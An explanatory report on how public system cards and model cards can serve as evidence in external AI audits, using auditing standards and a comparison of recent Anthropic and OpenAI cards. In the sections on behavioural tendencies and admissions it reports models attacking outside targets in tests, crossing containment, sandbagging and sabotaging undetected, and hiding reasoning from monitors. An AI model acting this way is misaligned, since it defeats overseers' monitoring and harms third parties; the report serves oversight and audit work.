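# Public technical disclosures by AI developers as evidence for external audit

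## Audit evidence and the documents that developers publish

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a document describing the tests it ran and the protections it added. Between releases it may publish safety policies, research papers and patents, and if it sells shares or bonds to the public, it files reports with a financial regulator. Regulators, insurers, customers and outside auditors read these documents for signs of whether a system is safe, but the developer that wrote them is also the party whose conduct is in question. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their standards.

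Several kinds of document deal directly with safety. A model card describes one trained model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card, which developers publish with a release, describes the model together with its safeguards, safety tests and deployment conditions. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capability levels will trigger which protections. In a risk report, the developer argues from evidence how large the risk from its models is. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Developers that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also write a Model Report on safety and security for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

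Other documents contain technical facts, though their purposes have little to do with safety. A patent has a specification, which describes an invention, and claims, which define what the law protects. Research papers and technical reports describe methods and results for other researchers. Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that outsiders can run it. Securities filings inform investors about the business and its risks, and the law punishes misleading statements in them.

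### Audit, evidence and assertion

An external audit is an examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria by a party independent of the developer, whether or not the developer hired that party. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" only for auditors the company hires, and call regulators, journalists and non-profits that it did not hire "third-party" auditors. For the most capable systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as requiring deep, secure access to non-public information, so published documents alone are not enough. They divide the work into verification, which is confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind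 it.

The United States and the United Kingdom define audit evidence in nearly the same way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, whether that information supports or contradicts management. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues the British edition of ISA 500, the international standard. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), missing information can also count as evidence, such as when management refuses to make a written statement that the auditor has requested.

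On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international text, proposed a new ISA 500 with a revised definition of audit evidence. The board is taking comments until 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027, so the existing definitions will stand for some time.

An assertion is a statement by the audited company, explicit or implied, that the auditor tests. The PCAOB sorts the assertions in financial statements into five classes: that the things listed exist or occurred, that the list is complete, that the amounts are right, that the company holds the rights and owes the obligations it reports, and that it has classified and described everything properly. It also lets auditors use other classes where those fit the risks better. Most of the five apply fairly easily to AI disclosures. A developer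 that publishes a table of test results is asserting that the tests took place, that the table omits nothing important, that the scores are correct and that the column labels describe what the testers measured.

Auditors judge evidence by its relevance, reliability and sufficiency. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the particular assertion being tested, which depends on the direction of the test. In the FRC's example, an auditor can check whether a company has overstated its debts by examining the debts in its books, but to check whether it has understated them, the auditor has to look outside the books, at unpaid invoices and later payments. A system card's account of dangerous capabilities has the same limitation as the books. An auditor who repeats the published tests may catch a wrong score, but will not find a test that the developer ran and left out.

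The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB's general rule is that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and that evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. One of the exceptions the FRC names is an independent source that lacks knowledge. This exception matters a great deal in AI because most outside evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, get only the access of an ordinary user. The developer's own staff may be less impartial than these evaluators but know far more about the model.

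Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher, and less when the evidence already in hand is better. More evidence of the same poor kind does not make up for its quality, so ten blog posts in which one company repeats a figure support that figure about as well as the first post alone.

An auditor may still use the company's own information. The PCAOB asks the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of that information, or the company's controls over them, and to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Answers from staff alone are never enough to support a conclusion about an important assertion. A system card is close to a carefully drafted answer from the staff, so auditors should treat it similarly.

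System cards also report work by outside testers, but these reports often fall short of independent evidence. When a company passes on electronic information from an external source, the PCAOB wants the auditor to understand where it came from and to test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent this. The FRC distinguishes a source that provides information suitable for a broad range of users from an expert whom management engages for its own purposes, and tells auditors to consider that expert's objectivity. An auditor reading a system card's summary of commissioned tests therefore has reason to question both the testers' objectivity and whether the developer changed their findings. The obvious remedy is to write to the testers directly, but Brundage and colleagues found that some developers do not name them.

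### Three uses of one sentence

An auditor can treat a published document as an assertion to test, as evidence that something is true or that the company knew it, and as a pointer to records worth requesting. Suppose a system card says, "Our classifier blocked 99% of harmful requests," where the classifier is a separate program that screens what users send to the model.

Before testing a developer's claim that its classifier blocks a given share of harmful requests, an auditor needs to know how the developer measured it. The classifier may have been running in the product that customers used or only in the laboratory, and the company may have tried several sets of requests and reported the best result. The auditor also needs to know who decided which requests were harmful and whether a half-answered request counted as blocked. Readers may assume that the figure describes real traffic when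 it describes a list of requests that the developer's staff wrote. Once these points are clear, the auditor can repeat the measurement, which financial auditors call reperformance.

A company's published statement that its classifier caught 99% of harmful requests in a test is weak evidence of the figure itself, because an auditor has only the company's word for it. The statement is better evidence that, on the date of publication, the company had a classifier and had measured it in some way. It is also good evidence that the company knew that roughly 1% of harmful requests had got past the classifier in its own test. At that rate, ten thousand out of a million such requests would get through. After publishing the statement, the company could hardly maintain that it had believed the classifier caught everything.

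The sentence is perhaps most useful as a guide to the specific records an auditor can request. A developer that reports a percentage should have a set of test requests, instructions for labelling them, a log of outcomes, the classifier's version number and the setting for how readily it blocks. It may also have a record of who judged the remaining 1% acceptable. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the developer refuses a request without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards already allow.

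### What an auditor asks about

A safety-relevant property is a feature of a system or its developer that bears on harm. The main ones are these:

- **Dangerous capabilities:** what the system can do, for example in helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The answer depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or repeated attempts.
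- **Behavioural tendencies:** what the system is inclined to do, such as deceiving users or taking destructive actions that nobody asked for.
- **Safeguards:** the classifiers, refusals, monitoring and account controls that stand between a capability and its misuse, and how well they hold under attack.
- **Training process:** the data, objectives and computing power that produced the model.
- **Security:** protection of the weights, research secrets and user data against theft and tampering.
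- **Internal use:** what the developer does with models inside the company, including models it never releases.
- **Governance:** who decides on a release, on what information, and who has the power to stop it.

Some harms fall into more than one category. In addition to misuse, unintended behaviour and failures of information security, Brundage and colleagues include a category for harms that arise from how people and systems interact, such as emotional dependence or the facilitation of self-harm.

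They also explain why the list has to cover the company as well as the model. An auditor can be right about the item examined but wrong about the risk, which they call an abstraction error. The released model may be the best behaved of many that the company runs. The company may change a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out in pieces when a program chains its actions together. Safeguards on the public product also don't help if the weights are stored on a poorly secured server, because whoever steals the weights can run them without the classifier. In each of these cases, the invented 99% figure could be accurate without showing that the risk is low. These problems especially affect system cards, because a system card describes one release.

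### How access limits the conclusion

An auditor's conclusions are limited by the kind of access the auditor has. Cen and Alur compare four kinds. With access to the training data, an auditor can look for warning signs, such as a group of people who hardly appear in it. With access to the training procedure, an auditor can see what the developer was optimising for. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the procedure early on might have asked about the effect of that weighting sooner.

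The model skeleton is the architecture and the way the components fit together, without the weights. When the platform X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed and half from others. Access to the trained model ranges from black-box access, which means sending queries and reading the answers, to inspecting every weight.

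Only access to the trained model supports firm conclusions about its behaviour, because the same data, procedure or skeleton can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Cen and Alur call this problem underspecification. A paper, patent or technical report at best describes the data, the procedure or the skeleton, so even a complete and truthful one could not establish how the released model behaves. However, black-box testing does not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and documents are often the only evidence an outsider has on those matters.

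Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong. A developer can change filters and settings between the test and deployment, and Brundage and colleagues warn that models may come to underperform strategically. Cen and Alur leave the question of how to make audits manipulation-proof to future work.

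Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test. An auditor may presume that the system complies and look for evidence strong enough to overturn that presumption, or may presume that it does not comply and leave the developer to show that it does. The choice determines who carries the burden of proof and affects who gains from disclosure. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company does best by handing over as little as possible. Cen and Alur find this weakness in New York City's Local Law 144, which calls for bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require statistically significant results but do not specify the presumption, and an employer whose tool is presumed compliant has reason to release only the minimum historical data.

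Suppose the invented classifier must block at least 99% of harmful requests, and the auditor sends it 100 drawn at random, of which three get through. If the auditor presumes that the classifier meets the requirement, this result is not enough to reject the developer's claim at the customary 5% significance level, because a classifier with a true blocking rate of 99% would let three or more through about 8% of the time. If the auditor instead presumes that the classifier falls short, even blocking all 100 would not establish the claim, because a classifier just under 99% would do so about 37% of the time. The developer would need 299 blocked requests in a row. With 100 requests, then, the starting presumption very nearly decides the outcome. Failing to reject the claim also does not confirm it because, as Cen and Alur point out, no test can give a statistically significant confirmation of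 its own starting presumption.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor checked and how much was accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues estimated the dates in the table in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness |
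|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on and off; a small amount of non-public information | The company's statements, largely at face value | Achievable; pilots have taken place |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least. Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; internal safety documents; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
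| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or a break in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

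At AAL-1, an auditor could test the hypothetical 99% claim by running a private set of harmful requests with the classifier on and off, but would still rely on the company's account of how the product works in practice. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use, which should reveal whether the company picked a favourable result from several. At AAL-3, the auditor would check whether the rate held up over the following years. An auditor would need AAL-4 to expect to catch a company secretly running a second system without the classifier.

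Audits at the lower two levels can reveal mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to reveal fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment beginning soon.

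### What disclosure can do without the company's consent

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not remove the need for such audits, because transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a company is. Many important details are rightly confidential, since describing how a safeguard works may help someone break it. Details that could be public often take an expert to interpret. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of self-certification gone wrong. Public information seldom gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They expect this gap in public information to widen as developers keep some dangerous systems in-house and publish less about misuse.

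The argument about disclosure is persuasive, but it does not follow that privileged access will do much better in the near term, when an auditor at AAL-1 still takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Some of the co-authors also work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would presumably benefit from demand for audits, though this is no reason to think them wrong.

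Another weakness of privileged access is that the company has to grant it. Participation is voluntary at present, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Arrangements for confidential access can reduce this problem but do not remove it. Anyone can read a published document. A journalist or a regulator can compare it with the company's other publications, or test its claims on the public product from an ordinary account. When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to perform the procedures necessary to resolve the matter, and an outsider can at least make the conflict known. A dated copy also preserves a record of what the company claimed at the time, even if the company later writes something different. An official with legal powers to demand records can use the document to identify which ones to demand. Even at the highest levels of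 assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public documents with private ones to detect selective disclosure.

An omission from a public document is harder to use as evidence than a statement in one. Studies of what system cards cover can identify the gaps, but the FRC's example of missing information as evidence is a request that management refused, and no one asked the developer about the topic its system card leaves out. The developer may have omitted it because the information is worth keeping secret, because the result was bad, or because no one ran the test. The omission is informative when a law or the developer's own published policy called for the disclosure.

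## What system cards and model cards contain

No authoritative standard defines what belongs in a model card, so it is hard to tell whether a developer left something out. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document. They later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, the site then adopted the card as a text file with a header of basic facts. Developers may skip the sections on bias, risks and limitations, and those who fill them in often write little.

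The largest developers went much further once they began describing whole systems. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models of 2025 and found that each company emphasised different things. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 covered the model's internal workings, its cheating on training tasks and its welfare. Meta covered the environmental footprint of Llama 4. Anthropic's May 2026 card was 244 pages long, according to the blog post *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). OpenAI's cards are shorter, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called one of them "stingy" by comparison in *GPT 5.5*.

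### Counting what developers disclose

Mamirov and colleagues also checked 100 Hugging Face model cards for 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but only about 20% addressed interpretability, which is how far people can explain a model's outputs from its inner workings. Of the figures in the paper's text, only the one for interpretability supports its claim that safety-critical topics often appear in fewer than half of the cards. Its finding about depth is stronger, since many of the cards that mentioned safety did so superficially.

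The cards are also hard to compare. The team counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a regulator who searched for one heading would miss many relevant sections.

In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models on a 100-point scale. A program searched the web for documentation on each item, three language models labelled what it found, and the majority label counted. The exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 across all 50 models. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

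The scoring scheme oddly gives a developer one point for reporting the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) but two for stating the model's token count (a measure of how much text it handles). The paper also gives the number of scored items as 23, although its table lists 36.

The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on data that developers provided, so it is better suited to showing what companies will disclose when asked. Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas used only what anyone can find online, which makes it better suited to showing what a regulator could learn without asking.

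Chae and colleagues examined the 500 open-weight models most downloaded from Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found model cards for 498, safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), and acceptable use policies for only 106. They also searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in 183. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered. The developer mattered far more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords than those from Alibaba's Qwen team.

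All these methods can count text that discloses very little. A keyword search counts "we tested for cyber misuse" and "we did not test for cyber misuse" alike. Chae and colleagues found many safety sections that consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe a test procedure or when the safeguards fail. Even when three language models label a text "detailed", the label means only that the text is specific, not that it is correct. Auditors can use the counts to find gaps across hundreds of developers, but they need to read a developer's card to judge that developer.

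### Two current cards side by side

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with its own *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a web page that condenses its system cards, gives many of the main figures. Anthropic refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for its verdict on misalignment, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend.

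In the table, "prompt injection" means an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is an Anthropic model available only to approved users. The last column lists questions that the statements in the other columns do not answer.

| Property | Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic and its summaries | GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI | What an auditor would still ask |
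|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Treated as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. 55.8% on an internal engineering test, against 85% expected of a model that could replace research staff. Equal to or above Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported | First OpenAI model at the Critical level for cybersecurity: with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | How hard did the testers try to draw out the full ability? Why 85%? |
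| Behavioural tendencies | Tried to cross a containment boundary in 1.5% of cases, all rated low severity | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol | How much did the AI judges miss? |
| Safeguards | Without product safeguards, refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases | With safeguards enabled, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases | What gets through the complete product? |
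| Training process | A "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data | "Diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information, then reinforcement learning | Which datasets, how large, and with how much computing power? |
| Security | Separate section on protecting the weights in the August risk report | Encryption and tighter access controls for stored copies of the model | Has an outsider tried to steal the weights? |
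| Internal use | Monitors that can read the model's reasoning almost always caught it doing hidden tasks in tests | Monitoring of all tool-using work, with alerts to staff who can stop it | How many alerts were there, and what did staff do? |
| Governance | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment judged "low" | Alignment tests that can block internal use. Work that did not meet the new controls paused | Who could have stopped the release, and did anyone object? |

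Some of these figures may not be comparable. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5.5 in 1.0% of cases and against Astra in 8.5%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan earlier in 2026, while Anthropic used a benchmark that Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the attacks were the same. Anthropic also tested without its extra protections, while OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled. An auditor would need both sets of attacks before calling one model safer.

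The amount of detail also varies. OpenAI gives the number of flags and the number of tasks, so a reader can confirm that Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. But OpenAI's section on data and training names no datasets and gives no quantities. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5, released in July, lists a knowledge cutoff date and the cloud providers and software used in development, but its summaries of the models released in September and October omit these.

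Sometimes a figure is easier to find in the documentation for another model. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught the model doing a hidden task when they could read its reasoning. The result for monitors that could not read the reasoning appears as a comparison in the summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. On one test, Haiku 5.5 completed the hidden task undetected 6% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Anthropic says its real monitors can read the reasoning, so the favourable result is the more relevant one today. An auditor would still want the 49% figure, because it indicates how much detection depends on that access.

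OpenAI's card includes results from outside testers that are less favorable to Astra than the company's own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI built an evaluation with planted targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inserting malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500.

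UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected its actions. The result may therefore overstate what Astra would do on a real network. Even so, a reader who saw only the planted-target test would have seen a result of zero, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results.

### Admissions against interest

OpenAI reports in point five of its safety overview that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, and it is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could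 deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. It can also do much more than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning.

In the full card, OpenAI adds that it has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly train the model directly on the content of its reasoning. If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems.

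An auditor gives a statement like this more weight than a claim that the model is safe, because a developer's commercial interest in making its product look good would not explain inventing a weakness. US courts accept some out-of-court statements against the speaker's own interest for a similar reason. OpenAI's statement also counts against misalignment monitoring, a safeguard that the company promotes in the same document and has extended to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers.

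The unfavourable fact deserves extra weight, but the reassurance around it does not. OpenAI says it is still confident in releasing Astra because alignment tests show that the model respects restrictions more often than its predecessor. But some of that evidence depends on the same reasoning text, because OpenAI judged the chain of thought to identify misaligned behaviour in the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. If Astra writes down less of its incriminating reasoning, poorer detection could account for some of the 53% fall in serious flags. It probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because Astra also did far better in workplace simulations that recorded harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, where the overall rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4%. An auditor should still ask how much the monitor missed before counting the 53% fall as support for the release.

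Anthropic's documents also include unfavourable results. In its card for Opus 5.5, the company reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated as an agent. According to the Hub, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. The card also shows that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

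The launch coverage would have given readers a rosier impression. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announces the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit and notes that the testing "still has limits". Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) relays the favourable result from roughly 2,000 scenarios. The refusal figures matter even if both accounts are accurate.

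Admissions can serve a developer's interests too. A company may disclose a weakness because outsiders would soon find it, or to avoid being accused later of hiding it. An auditor should give more weight to an admission that only the company could have made. The fall in Astra's monitorability comes closer to that than a refusal rate, which anyone with an account could estimate.

### The model tested and the model served

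Developers often test a model in a different form from the one customers use. OpenAI ran most of its safety tests without the surrounding safeguards to see the model's own behaviour. Anthropic ran its capability tests for Claude Fable 5.1 on Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Testing the bare model is suitable for measuring a dangerous capability, since someone who stole the model would have it in that form, but less suitable for predicting what a customer will see.

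A system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, can make a large difference to how the model behaves. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 treated opposing political views alike, the model scored 86.2% through the API, which developers use to build their own products, and 95.7% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt. The company also found that Opus 5.5 would comment on users' bodies when they shared photographs, for example on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. The system prompt on claude.ai mitigated this, but a business that builds on the API has to write its own.

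OpenAI tested Astra in workplace tasks with and without a policy that tells it when to ask the user's permission. The policy reduced Astra's rate of unintended harmful outcomes only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, but reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's from 18.8% to 8.0%. A card that reported only one setting would have given a quite different picture of how much Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Model versions also change. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of Astra. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may not be exactly the model that the earlier card described. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An auditor of dots would want to know which of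 the original tests OpenAI repeated on them.

For each reported figure, an auditor needs to know the model's version number, the instructions it was given, the safeguards that were active and the date of the test. Below the second level of assurance defined by Brundage and colleagues, the auditor must rely on the company's statement that the tested model is the one customers use.

### Cards that change, and models without one

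Developers revise cards after publication. OpenAI had added six entries to the Astra card's change log by 29 September. On 9 September, six days after the release, it removed a chart, expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, and stressed that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had configured wrongly. A customer who read only the original card would have had the wrong health scores and a weaker warning about the alignment tests.

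Anthropic has corrected a claim about training data in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The card originally said that the model was trained only on the published training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles used to test reasoning. According to the change log, Anthropic had also trained the model on the public test puzzles, and a chart in the card showed scores on that test set. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on puzzles it had not used in training. An auditor assessing the old chart would most want to know whether the model had already seen the test, and the correction changes the answer from no to yes.

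In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally described a commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. In one of the card's smallest edits, made four days after the first logged edit, the company changed this to "all future frontier models" and explained that it was restoring the wording of the Opus 4.5 card. The explanation is plausible, but the extra word could exempt a small model that outperforms Opus 4.5. An auditor who wants to hold the company to the commitment has to know which text applied on which day. In this case an outsider could compare the two versions, because the original, which had no change log, was also available from the company's servers.

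Anthropic changed both the card for Claude Fable 5 and the safeguard it described. A Hacker News reader quoted the card on the day it appeared. Anthropic had introduced measures to make the model less effective at helping people build competing frontier models, and wrote that these "will not be visible to the user". In a later version, Anthropic describes a safeguard that switches the user to an Opus model instead, and explains in the change log that the measures no longer differ in nature from its other safeguards. Someone who had only the later description would not learn how the model originally behaved for users. A forum comment is poor evidence by itself, but Anthropic's change log supports this one.

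The developers logged these edits, but a log can be published late. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks company policies, recorded on 14 July that Anthropic had added a change log covering earlier updates to the Claude Sonnet 5 card. If that is right, readers were for a time using an edited card without a list of the edits. A log also includes only what the developer chooses to enter, so it is safest for an auditor to save a copy of the card on the day of release and compare it with later versions.

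Some models never get their own card. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a software vendor's list of model documents, has "no formal card" beside GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano and links to the launch post instead, though a vendor's list is weak evidence that no document exists. It lists the GPT-5 card for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Shared cards are a more common problem, since results for a large model may not hold for a small one with the same name. OpenAI handled this differently in September by adding an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card.

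### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers explain some of their omissions. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models score so well on them that the results no longer separate one model from another. It says it removed the chart on 9 September to reduce confusion and plans to publish more about its monitoring later. Retiring an easy test is reasonable, but auditors then lose a useful record, because a safety score that stays near 100% for years is good evidence that nothing has got worse. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing.

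Anthropic tests some models less because it considers them less dangerous. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests of its ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and left out the tests with human experts and participants. For automated AI research, it reasoned that Haiku 5.5 does not cross the higher threshold because Opus 5.5 did not and Haiku 5.5 is much less capable. An auditor checking that verdict therefore has to examine the evidence for Opus 5.5, which includes the 55.8% score and outside testing by METR. This approach saves a good deal of work, but if the tests underestimated the larger model's abilities, the error carries over to every smaller model judged against it. When Opus 5 came out, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying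 on impressions.

Mamirov and colleagues offer less flattering explanations for incomplete documentation. Good documentation takes staff and time, and a company in a hurry to release may give it lower priority. Details about data, training methods and architecture can help competitors. The engineers, safety researchers and communications staff who have the relevant facts often work separately, and there are several competing templates with different reporting requirements. Outsiders have few practical ways to check whether a card is complete, so a developer that leaves something out is unlikely to be caught.

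## How much a published test result can show

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o1, had also scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at this work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

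*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI stated which format it used, and that SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. Nobody had hidden anything, but few readers would have known that the format mattered.

An auditor who has established the model version and the active safeguards still needs to know who ran the test, how they elicited and scored the result, how many attempts they made and what baseline they used. Safeguards and elicitation determine the direction in which a result is likely to be wrong. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refused half the questions, someone who gets round the refusals may find that it is much more capable than its score suggests. Poor prompting can also hide ability. A measured capability is therefore best read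 as a minimum, while a measured rate of safe behaviour is closer to a maximum because a better attacker will usually lower it.

The number of attempts changes what a score means, because an average over five attempts describes typical behaviour, while the best of five is closer to what a patient user could get. A baseline gives the reader something to compare the score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which showed that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the expert scores came from the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. Even so, a reader learns more from the comparison with experts than from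 the model's improvement over its predecessors.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them.

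| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability tested and the kind of attacker it would help; which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability; an example question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring, with any change from the designer's method; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an automated grader: the underlying model, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another grader |
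| Elicitation (3) | The exact model versions; the active safeguards and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools, sampling methods and limits on computing time |
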